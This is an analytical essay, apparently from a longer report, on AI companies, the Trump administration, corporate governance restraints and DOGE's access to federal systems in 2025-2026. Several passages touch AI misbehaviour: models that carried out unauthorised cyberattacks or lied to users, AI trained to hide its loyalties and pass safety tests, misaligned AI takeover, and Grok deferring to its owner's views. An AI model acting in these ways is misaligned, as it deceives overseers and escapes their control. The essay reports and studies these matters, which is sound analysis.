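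Jay Clayton chairs the Force, and its other leaders include Emil Michael, who runs research at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump told it to keep America ahead in AI and to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious groups and others. El Cronista found nothing that gave it power to enforce the Accord.

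In November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which will work with Clayton's. The new task force absorbs the one the department set up in January to carry out the order against state laws. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that, when the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI investigation or seek charges. Large departments often coordinate like this to avoid duplicating work, but the arrangement would also let a few political appointees learn early about a case against a favoured company and perhaps stop it. There is no public evidence so far that they have done this.

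The government's treatment of AI companies in 2026 suggests that the two were not simply acting together. The government delayed GPT-5.6, had access to Anthropic's best models suspended for a time, and was still fighting Anthropic in court when Amodei signed the Accord. An administration that only wanted to please AI companies would have done none of this. Someone who fears that they are acting together could reply that a president keeps the other companies cooperative by punishing the one that refuses. The answer depends on whether officials are tougher on companies with dangerous models or on companies that have annoyed the president, which is hard to tell from so few cases.

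On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January.

### The companies' own case

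The companies defend working with the government partly by citing national security. OpenAI said that Stargate would help "protect the national security of America and its allies". If China's armed forces get advanced AI, it would be reckless to deny it to America's. That is a good reason to sell to the Pentagon, but it doesn't explain why an executive should also fund the president's political committee.

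They also argue that public servants should have tools as good as those in private business. Such access can counter the concentration of power. Anthropic offered its $1 licence to all three branches of government, so congressional staff and judges could use the same model as the officials they are supposed to check. Giving access only to the president's team would be much more dangerous. But ordinary licences help only if the other branches get models about as capable as those the companies supply to the military and the intelligence agencies.

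A third argument is that companies can make government use of AI safer by taking part in it. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let government scientists test their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Anthropic had set limits on military use in its dealings with the Pentagon, which a company that refused all defence work could not have done. This influence depends on a company being willing to give up government work, which gets harder as that work becomes a bigger part of its business.

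Finally, executives can say that they have no practical alternative to courting the president, because frontier AI needs building permits, imported chips and a great deal of electricity. A hostile president can obstruct all three, which is also why critics doubt that the companies would stand up to him. But a company can need permits without needing the president's friendship. Construction for Stargate began before Trump endorsed it, and Anthropic won its Pentagon contract without donating to his inauguration.

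## The view that these events say little about advanced AI

The views described so far all use recent events to draw conclusions about AI much more capable than anything that existed at the time. Many people don't accept that inference. Some think the events had little to do with AI. Others think AI will spread too slowly to help someone trying to seize power, or that it will escape that person's control. Critics of the technology industry complain that talk of future AI hides the power that companies and officials are already taking.

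### Ordinary struggles over money and office

Most of what happened at OpenAI could have happened at a company that made something else. Poor planning by directors, a pending share sale and job offers from a large investor could undo a firing in many industries, and staff at the Market Basket supermarkets had already got their own fired boss back.

The political events can look just as ordinary. Companies gave money to a new president, a new administration tried to take control of the civil service, and the Pentagon fell out with a supplier over contract terms. The industry's size has precedents too. The journalist Derek Thompson, summarising the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in May 2026, gave railways, Standard Oil and AT&T as examples of how new technologies create bubbles and monopolies.

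If rich industries produce struggles like these all the time, one more should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the world is heading for an AI-enabled power grab, and that a crisis like OpenAI's had a 30% chance of happening if it is and a 25% chance if it isn't. After the crisis, they should raise their estimate from 10% to about 12%. Raising it to 25% would make sense only if the crisis were three times as likely in a world heading for a power grab as in one that wasn't. These numbers are invented, but it's hard to see why the true ratio would be anywhere near three.

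The best reply is that the argument about power grabs has two parts. The first is that AI would do the work of people who can now refuse to do it, and OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 provides almost no evidence about that. The second is about people and institutions. An ordinary power struggle is good evidence about them, because the same kinds of boards, contracts and courts will have to restrain leaders who have better AI. For example, Altman had said that the board could fire him, and the five-day crisis directly tested that claim.

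The objection also applies better to 2023 than to 2026. By September 2026, six companies had promised to monitor their models for unintended hacking, a promise nobody would ask of an ordinary company such as a supermarket. The objection would be much weaker still if someone won one of these struggles because AI did work that people had refused to do.

### AI as a pretext

Other critics agree that the AI of the time was not very capable but think it mattered a great deal anyway. Less than three weeks after Trump created DOGE, Salvaggio (2025) called AI "a technology for manufacturing excuses" in *Anatomy of an AI Coup*.

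An official who wants to close a government office normally has to argue that the country can do without it. If he says that AI can do the office's work, people argue about the AI instead. The AI only has to look like a plausible substitute for the staff until they are gone, along with their knowledge of how the office works and what it is for. Whoever writes the replacement chatbot's instructions can then change the office's purpose. If the chatbot fails, the government needs the chatbot's makers even more, because only they can repair it. Salvaggio thought that the executive branch could use this method to take over spending decisions that the Constitution gives to Congress.

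Salvaggio also blamed warnings about existential risk. In his view, years of lobbying had convinced legislators that AI was a security threat that only Silicon Valley's technical elite could control, which meant this elite would gain from any crisis. He quoted the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote that the atomic bomb requires a rigid, centralised chain of command. Salvaggio feared that people would accept the same kind of command over AI merely because they believed it was like the bomb. Aschenbrenner's case for a government project is a fair example of this reasoning.

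AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* makes a related case about companies, describing AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". The institute also objects to companies invoking a race with China for AGI, because this makes any limit on their power look unpatriotic, like an attempt to block the Apollo programme.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio answers the complaint about distraction by saying that people can worry about both. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he gives human extinction special weight but says that severe threats to democracy also deserve much more attention than they get. Fear of superintelligence doesn't always lead people to favour central control. The prospect of superintelligence was the main reason Forethought's researchers distrusted a single government project.

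It also matters whether the AI works, because people tend to stop accepting an excuse that is false. If a chatbot can't process veterans' benefits, veterans will complain to Congress. Congress can pay to rehire the staff, though it can't easily recover everything they knew. If the system works well, people have less to complain about, so the change is more likely to last. Salvaggio admitted that much of his forecast assumed "a passive public, a compliant bureaucracy, and a do-nothing Congress."

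Salvaggio's argument conflicts with the claim that these were ordinary struggles in which AI hardly mattered. If DOGE was just another attempt to cut the civil service, it would have targeted the same offices under some other slogan. In Salvaggio's account, though, claims about AI made it possible to push through cuts that would have been rejected in an open debate. A sceptic could use one explanation for OpenAI and the other for DOGE, but can't use both to dismiss DOGE as evidence about advanced AI.

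Staffing records could help settle this. If agencies where officials promised AI replacements lost no more people than similar agencies where nobody mentioned AI, the promises had little effect and Salvaggio's argument would be weaker. If they lost many more, the ordinary-politics explanation would be hard to defend. Salvaggio's argument would also be weaker if agencies regularly abandoned AI that failed and rehired their staff.

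### How quickly AI can spread

The best-known argument for calm is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change the world about as profoundly as electricity did, but slowly, because a new capability has little effect until somebody builds a product, people learn to use it, and organisations and laws adjust. Most of these limits lie outside the AI, so better AI can't remove them. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not replacing it are well known.

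*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on whether those people use it and what for. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, less than 1% of users chose them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

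This would hinder anyone trying to use AI to seize power. AI that could run a ministry would be of limited use to them until the ministry had reorganised around it, which could take years, during which courts, unions and legislators could object. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events such as elections. If they are right, AI might not be much better than an experienced adviser at predicting which generals would resist a coup.

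However, their figures come mostly from people who were free to ignore AI. A power grab needs AI in only a few places, such as a laboratory, an army or some ministries, and the person in charge can order everyone there to use it. The guide gives a small example of one decision changing how people use AI. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the model for its users, and the use of thinking models rose dramatically.

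Narayanan and Kapoor similarly conceded in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They were discussing misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, but an AI company's chief executive is in much the same position, because his staff already use the best models. A president who wants robot soldiers, by contrast, has to buy them, test them and fit them into an army. Slow adoption is therefore a better reason to doubt that a military takeover will happen soon than to doubt that an insider could misuse a company's AI.

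They also think that normal government can cope with new technology, and American history gives them some support. The government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed building a backdoor for itself into encryption products, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually reversed the restrictions. They admit that it doesn't always go this way, since the FBI's surveillance grew after terrorists started using dynamite, and the public accepted it.

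Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentrated power, but they expect it to come partly from the response to AI. Narayanan told a World Bank conference that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power. In their 2026 essay, they warn against emergency measures that a president can take alone, and count the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a worrying example of government control. They would rather spend money on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws.

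Resilience depends on Congress passing and funding laws, and on agencies working together. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the federal government is bad at this. They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency and auditing. That is a serious problem if existing checks are to adapt in time. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) adds that AI could damage the institutions that must adapt, by making decisions harder to understand and shifting authority to the companies that supply the models. An agency that received a million AI-written objections to a new rule, for instance, might miss the few thousand that citizens wrote themselves.

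Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. A more direct test would be whether a large army or ministry could hand its main work to AI and dismiss most of its staff within about a year, despite the legal obstacles. Even one such case would make it hard to keep relying on the slow diffusion of AI.

### Whether a ruler would stay in control

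All the arguments about who should run AI depend on it obeying somebody. Bengio says that nobody knows how to make AGI behave as its developers intend. If nobody learns how in time, anyone who seized power with AI might soon lose that power to the AI, so who won at OpenAI or the Pentagon would matter less.

A reader commenting on Forethought's paper on a single Western project objected that its reasoning seemed to "hinge entirely" on a low probability of AI takeover, because concentrated power is a human problem only if humans keep the power. The reader didn't want the Pentagon or any company to control humanity's future, but preferred almost any group of people to AI that nobody controlled.

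Another commenter argued that more projects mean more chances of disaster, comparing building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned AIs. If destroying is easier than protecting, one bad draw could be disastrous even after many good ones. With a 5% risk per draw, two independent projects have about a 10% chance of at least one bad draw, and six have about 26%. But the risks might not be independent. If all the projects train their AI in the same way, they will probably succeed or fail together, so each extra project will add much less danger.

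One of the paper's authors replied that a single responsible company might make the others safer, either by solving alignment and sharing the solution or by producing experimental results so alarming that the others became more careful. The author preferred five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The critic doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors, and later pointed out that customers had kept using models that blatantly lied to them. The author accepted that point, had also become more worried about racing, and came to think that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

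Someone who fears misalignment could go further and welcome a human power grab, but the argument for doing so is weakest when the power grab is most likely to succeed. Suppose a human power grab would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If there were otherwise a 20% chance of an AI takeover, a ruler who prevented it by ending the race between developers would cut the expected loss from 20% to 10%. But he is most likely to seize and keep power if his AI obeys him, and in that case the risk of an AI takeover was probably lower than 20% to begin with. If it was 2%, his coup raised the expected loss from 2% to 10%.

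Davidson replies that the two dangers, human takeover and misaligned AI, mostly grow together. A plotter might train AI to hide its loyalties and pass every safety test, as a misaligned AI would also need to do. The plotter might also put the AI in charge of weapons without proper checks and follow plans they don't fully understand. Many precautions, including alignment audits and better protection of model weights, therefore help against both dangers. The exception is the single project, which Davidson guesses would raise the risk of a human takeover but lower the risk from misaligned AI.

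People who worry mainly about misalignment also have reasons to care about politics. One commenter abandoned a draft post about a government project after considering who would run it. The commenter expected Trump to appoint someone who didn't understand or care about the dangers.

In that discussion, the author who defended having several projects wrote that there was basically no empirical evidence that AI seeks power by default. Since then, AI models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, which doesn't prove that they seek power but makes it harder to assume they will obey. The objection would be weaker if very capable models followed their instructions for several years in difficult tests, including tests where they had good reason to think nobody was watching.

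## Can a company's own rules restrain its leaders?

A rule meant to restrain a chief executive does little if only his allies can use it, or if he can abolish it when it gets in his way. OpenAI's board had the power to fire Altman and used it in 2023, but he was reinstated after staff and investors opposed the board. Since then, OpenAI has restructured, Anthropic has sold shares to the public under an unusual governance system, and a lawsuit has revealed what OpenAI's founders wrote to each other about control.

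### Contracts that kept former staff quiet

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused and expected to forfeit about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

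Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, which would mean the threat had worked without being carried out. He said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. The signature doesn't prove that he read them. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

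The story broke days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but Fortune reported that the team never received it. Nobody outside the company could enforce that promise, and employees could do little except leave. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. Employees who resign in this way warn the public, but their departure also leaves the company with fewer of the people most likely to object next time.

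In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to tolerate open debate, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted protection for employees who go public with confidential information after other routes have failed. Companies can fairly object to that last request, because an employee who is wrong about a risk could still reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses.

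OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee. But Altman sat on that committee until September 2024, so it was a poor place to take a complaint about him.

### What the founders wrote, and what they said under oath

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public a 2017 dispute among its founders. They were planning a company that could raise money, and by OpenAI's account Musk wanted a majority of the shares, control of the board and the job of chief executive. That September, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". The founders had started OpenAI partly because they feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could become an AGI dictator, and Sutskever thought it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become one. In the same email, he asked Sam Altman why he cared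 so much about the title of chief executive and how AGI connected to his political goals.

The email shows that the founders feared one-person control long before ChatGPT existed, though it isn't neutral evidence about Musk, because Sutskever was also bargaining over his own position. Musk didn't get control and left the board in February 2018. His colleagues could refuse him because he didn't yet have the power he was asking for and he needed them to build the AI. The nonprofit board they later relied on had the harder task of taking power from a chief executive who already had it.

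In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever described how hard it was to hold Altman to account. In the autumn of 2023 he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He used a disappearing email because he feared the memo would leak. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati. He had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned, which supports the critics who thought the board acted carelessly.

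He also testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He was waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, and three directors happened to leave in 2023. The board had the legal power to remove Altman throughout that year, but that power was of no use until the membership changed. A chief executive who managed board vacancies more carefully might never have faced a vote.

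At the trial in spring 2026, Murati and former directors repeated their doubts about Altman's honesty, but the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk argued that the company had broken the charitable promise on which he had given it money. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that he was demanding $150 billion. On 18 May the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the verdict form required them to stop at that point. The judge adopted the jury's finding two days later.

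Musk asked for an immediate final judgment so he could appeal. When Mondaq reviewed the case, some time after 10 August, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not appealed. His claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restrict competition were still pending, though the judge doubted them and had appointed a mediator.

A donor's lawsuit is therefore a weak restraint. It needs a rich plaintiff, who in this case was also a competitor. It must also be filed before a deadline, and it is hard to know when to sue if a company changes its purpose in small steps over ten years.

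### OpenAI's new structure

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into an ordinary public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have received shares and lost control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The company completed a revised version of the plan on 28 October 2025.

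The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Investors' profits were no longer capped. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

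The attorneys general attached conditions. On matters of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt the release of a model. Kolter may observe the company's board but not sit on it. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not also directors of the company. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

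Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that the OpenAI Foundation's power to replace the company's directors will restrain anyone much. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Altman had chosen the current directors and that nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The first claim is a little overstated, since the old directors helped negotiate who would replace them. The overlap is a more serious problem. If the company's directors come to trust a chief executive too much, almost the same people will decide for the Foundation whether to replace those directors.

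Fried also thinks a mission's guardians can damage it. He and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever let independent directors overrule the company to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner, and several American states sold their Unilever investments in response. Unilever then gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream and later spun off its ice cream business. In Fried's view, OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of their aim, because Altman stayed while they and many safety researchers left.

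In both cases, guardians started a public fight and lost. The cases reveal little about guardians who get their way quietly, for example when a chief executive drops a plan because he expects a veto.

### Anthropic's trust before and after the listing

Anthropic designed a restraint on its leaders while it was still a young company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special share that lets them elect directors. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company.

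The original design gave stockholders a way to overrule the trustees. Lawyers who advised on the trust wrote in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that this would take a supermajority, which would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. AI Lab Watch fears that trustees will always give way. Fried, who fears instead that they will wreck a company, regards the stockholders' power to overrule them as the trust's best feature, because trustees who can lose their jobs will avoid reckless fights.

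Outsiders couldn't settle the argument because the trust's terms were secret. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that they were still secret on 22 October 2026, about a month before the company went public.

Even the powers that Anthropic had disclosed were not fully in use. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust could fill four of the seven board seats, but one of its directors resigned in May 2026 and it had not replaced him by 7 October. For about five months, this left the trust without a majority, with three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders, including Dario Amodei, who as chief executive could break a tie.

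Anthropic went public in November 2026 at an offer price of $83 a share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after costs. To go public, the company had to disclose much more about who controls it.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes a new share that gives its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Four of them can decide how to vote it. Each founder can give away or sell 98% of their stock and still have a say (Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). If the founders can't agree, the share's votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026).

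The trust still formally elects a majority of the board, but it now needs the founders' cooperation to fill the seat that gives it that majority. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* describes the arrangement. The trust alone elects three directors, and the founders can decide who fills three other seats. The trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

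The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Only the board could do that, normally with four of its seven votes. The trust would therefore need the votes of all three of its own directors and of a seventh director whom the founders had accepted.

The power to overrule the trust also seems to have moved. In June, Fried said that investors held it, but in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets it as now held jointly by the founders and employees. This makes the trust weaker against the founders, whom it currently most needs to be able to restrain. Employees could refuse to help them, and many joined Anthropic because they care about safety. But 97% of OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive against the board, so it would be unwise to count on a refusal.

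Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. The trust may then restrain the founders' successors better than it restrains the founders. The founders justify the arrangement by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", a phrase The Standard quotes from the filing. Their control protects the company from shareholders who might want it to cut spending on safety, but offers no protection if the founders themselves are the problem.

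### Control over Grok's instructions

An incident at Musk's company xAI is a small example of how people inside a company can steer an AI system that the public already uses. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects. The company said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot works from, which users normally don't see. It didn't name the person or explain their motive. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks on changes and monitor the system around the clock.

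Users noticed within hours because Grok was answering in public on X. They might never have noticed a change to a model used only by an army or a few ministers. The episode also involved a crude instruction, and publishing a model's prompt would not reveal a secret loyalty trained into the model itself.

In July 2025, users found that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on divisive subjects, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found nothing in the prompt telling Grok to do so. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own, identified xAI as its maker, and searched for the company's or Musk's views in order to match them. xAI then changed the prompt.

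If that explanation is right, nobody had to order the model to defer to the owner. Singular loyalty could therefore arise in a company's AI, which would favour the company's leader because nobody trained it to do otherwise. A rule against secret instructions would not have prevented the model's deference.

xAI also had little outside restraint. It began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC reported, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose.

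| Restraint | Who can use it | Who can weaken or remove it | Has it stopped a leader who resisted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Four of its six directors | In practice, staff and investors | For five days |
| Employees' freedom to speak | Anyone willing to risk their job and shares | Management, through contracts | In part: OpenAI dropped its exit terms after press reports |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its directors, and its safety committee for releases | OpenAI's directors, after notifying the attorneys general | No public case |
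| Anthropic's trust | Its five trustees | Founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz | No public case |
| xAI's review of prompt changes | xAI's staff | xAI's management | No public case, and someone bypassed it in 2025 |

### The case for outside law

Most of the people who can use these restraints depend on the company for their pay, shares or information. The attorneys general of Delaware and California did not, and they are the only people known to have made OpenAI's leaders give up a major plan. They could go to court to block the conversion, and Altman had no power over their jobs or their staff. OpenAI had to leave the nonprofit in control, but it still got most of what it wanted, including an end to the profit cap.

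State attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI because it began as a charity, and state officials supervise what happens to a charity's assets. Anthropic, Meta and xAI were never charities, so no attorney general has the same power over them.

The law on public benefit corporations is a weaker substitute. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, and they must own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Going public therefore lowered the threshold at Anthropic from $30 billion, which is 2% of the $1.5 trillion valuation investors expected, to $2 million. A campaign group could now raise enough to sue, but it would probably lose, because judges give directors wide freedom to balance profit against a purpose as vague as the benefit of humanity.

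Whistleblower law helps outsiders learn what is going on inside a company. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Federal rules already forbid companies to do that, so the contracts seemed to deny employees a right they had. Such a right is more durable than a company's promise because a new chief executive can't withdraw it.

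The "Right to Warn" signatories had argued that existing law mostly protected people who reported crimes, and California has since filled part of that gap. Since January 2026, a state law has barred large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no other law. These companies must also provide an anonymous channel for reports and pass them on to their directors. The law's definition of catastrophe covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, models that commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control. But a model that obeyed illegal orders from the company's chief executive might fit none of these categories. An employee who discovered such orders would probably have to rely on California's older protection for people who report crimes.

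Protecting employees from dismissal also doesn't stop a plot by itself. Someone has to notice the plot, report it in time and reach an official who is willing to act. If a chief executive were working with the president, an employee who went to a federal agency might be reporting to officials the president could fire. California's attorney general, whom the state's voters elect, would be a safer choice.

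## Can AI replace the officials an executive depends on? The evidence from DOGE

In the first weeks of Trump's second term, several senior civil servants refused to let DOGE into federal computer systems. Most of them soon lost their posts, and DOGE got in. People who fear AI-enabled coups saw a familiar pattern, in which a small group acting for a leader gets past the officials who might have stopped it. But the administration replaced those officials with other people. Although DOGE used AI for some of its work, often badly, there is little evidence that AI took over the job of anyone who had refused an order.

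### What DOGE was in law

Trump created DOGE by renaming an existing office of technologists, the US Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service and moving it within his executive office so that its head reported to his chief of staff. It was not a government department, because only Congress can create one. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), also set up a temporary organisation inside the service that would close on 4 July 2026. It required every agency head to appoint a DOGE team of at least four people, typically including an engineer, a lawyer and a human resources specialist.

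Agency heads also had to give DOGE "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records", as far as the law allowed. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets an agency show personal records to its own employees if they need them for their work. Members of DOGE teams were formally employees of the agencies they worked in. Much of the litigation was therefore about whether they needed the records they had asked for.

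Musk's position was less clear. He was a special government employee, a temporary employee who works no more than 130 days a year. In February 2025 the White House told a court that he was only a senior adviser with no formal power to make decisions. Two weeks later Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE.

His staff was small. In *DOGE* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, identified 206 people who held DOGE positions in the president's executive office during DOGE's first year. That count left out people who worked only in the agencies. Even with them, DOGE was small compared with the federal government's civilian workforce of about 2.4 million, so it could do little without help from people already there.

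### The officials who refused

David Lebryk ran the Treasury's payment operations, which send out most federal money. In January 2025 he resisted requests from Musk's associates for access to the payment systems, and the administration put him on leave. He retired on 31 January, and the new Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, approved the access. A member of the Treasury's DOGE team later took over Lebryk's former duties.

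At the Social Security Administration, acting commissioner Michelle King left in February after a dispute over DOGE's request for data. Trump passed over her senior colleagues and replaced her with Leland Dudek, a mid-level official who said the agency had put him on leave for helping DOGE.

Musk's aides locked career officials at the Office of Personnel Management out of databases on federal workers, according to Reuters. Two security chiefs at USAID, the foreign aid agency, lost access to their offices after trying to keep DOGE staff away from classified material. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) resisted for longer, and at first agreed to show a DOGE engineer only anonymised records. Its acting commissioner, Melanie Krause, resigned in April 2025 after the Treasury agreed to share taxpayers' data with the immigration authorities, though DOGE was not a party to that agreement.

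In each agency, the president needed only one person willing and authorized to approve access, and he could usually appoint that person himself.

### What DOGE could do at the Treasury

GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) later reconstructed some of DOGE's access to Treasury systems. One DOGE employee could view, copy and print data in three payment systems. For about a day, he also had permission to change data in one of them, because an administrator had misread a repeatedly amended request. He didn't log in to that system until after the bureau had corrected the mistake, and GAO found no sign that he had changed anything.

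He did break other rules by emailing unencrypted payment information to another agency's DOGE team without approval. According to FedScoop, the Treasury bureau told GAO that the disclosure was "low risk" because the list had no Social Security numbers or addresses, but it couldn't document that its privacy office agreed. The bureau had fully applied five of the 14 security controls that GAO checked.

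A second DOGE employee had no account of his own, but he could ask Treasury staff to open any payment system and show him what he wanted on their screens. The computers recorded only the staff member who was logged in, so nobody can now list everything the DOGE employee saw.

These findings cover the period up to 11 April 2025, and GAO is still investigating what happened afterwards. They suggest that DOGE did not secretly rewrite the payment records in that period, despite early fears that it had. They also show that an insider can see a lot without leaving a record.

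### What the courts allowed

A court barred the Treasury's DOGE team from the payment systems on 8 February 2025, then allowed limited access in April. Judge Ellen Hollander blocked DOGE's access to Social Security data in March and issued a longer-lasting order on 17 April. DOGE staff could still see anonymised data after completing the usual training and background checks, but they had to explain in writing why they needed a particular person's records.

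This was close to how the agency normally looked for fraud. According to a former acting chief of staff, investigators began with anonymised data and looked at individual files only when something seemed suspicious. Hollander repeatedly asked why DOGE needed more than that and found the government's answers imprecise and contradictory.

The full appeals court voted nine to six to leave her limits in place. On 6 June, in *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended the limits while the case continued. The majority listed the legal factors it had considered but didn't explain how they applied. Three justices disagreed. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that the government had shown no harm from waiting, other than that it "cannot be bothered to wait".

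In August an appeals panel also lifted a block covering three other agencies (the Treasury, the Education Department and the personnel office). The majority described a "multiplicative problem", according to Mahomet Daily. Plaintiffs who must win several separate points can be likely to win each one but unlikely to win the case. With four independent points and a 70% chance on each, for example, the chance of winning all four is about 24% (0.7⁴).

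The unions kept losing their bids to have courts restrict DOGE before a full trial. In April 2026 the full appeals court threw out Hollander's Social Security order because the plaintiffs had not shown that they were likely to suffer irreparable harm. The court based this on the evidence she had when she issued the order, as Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026) explains. By the time of the appeals ruling, the government had admitted that some of that evidence was wrong.

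### The government's corrections

On 16 January 2026 the Justice Department corrected six false statements it had submitted to Judge Hollander. Five were in sworn statements by Social Security officials and one was in the department's brief, according to the law professor Vladeck.

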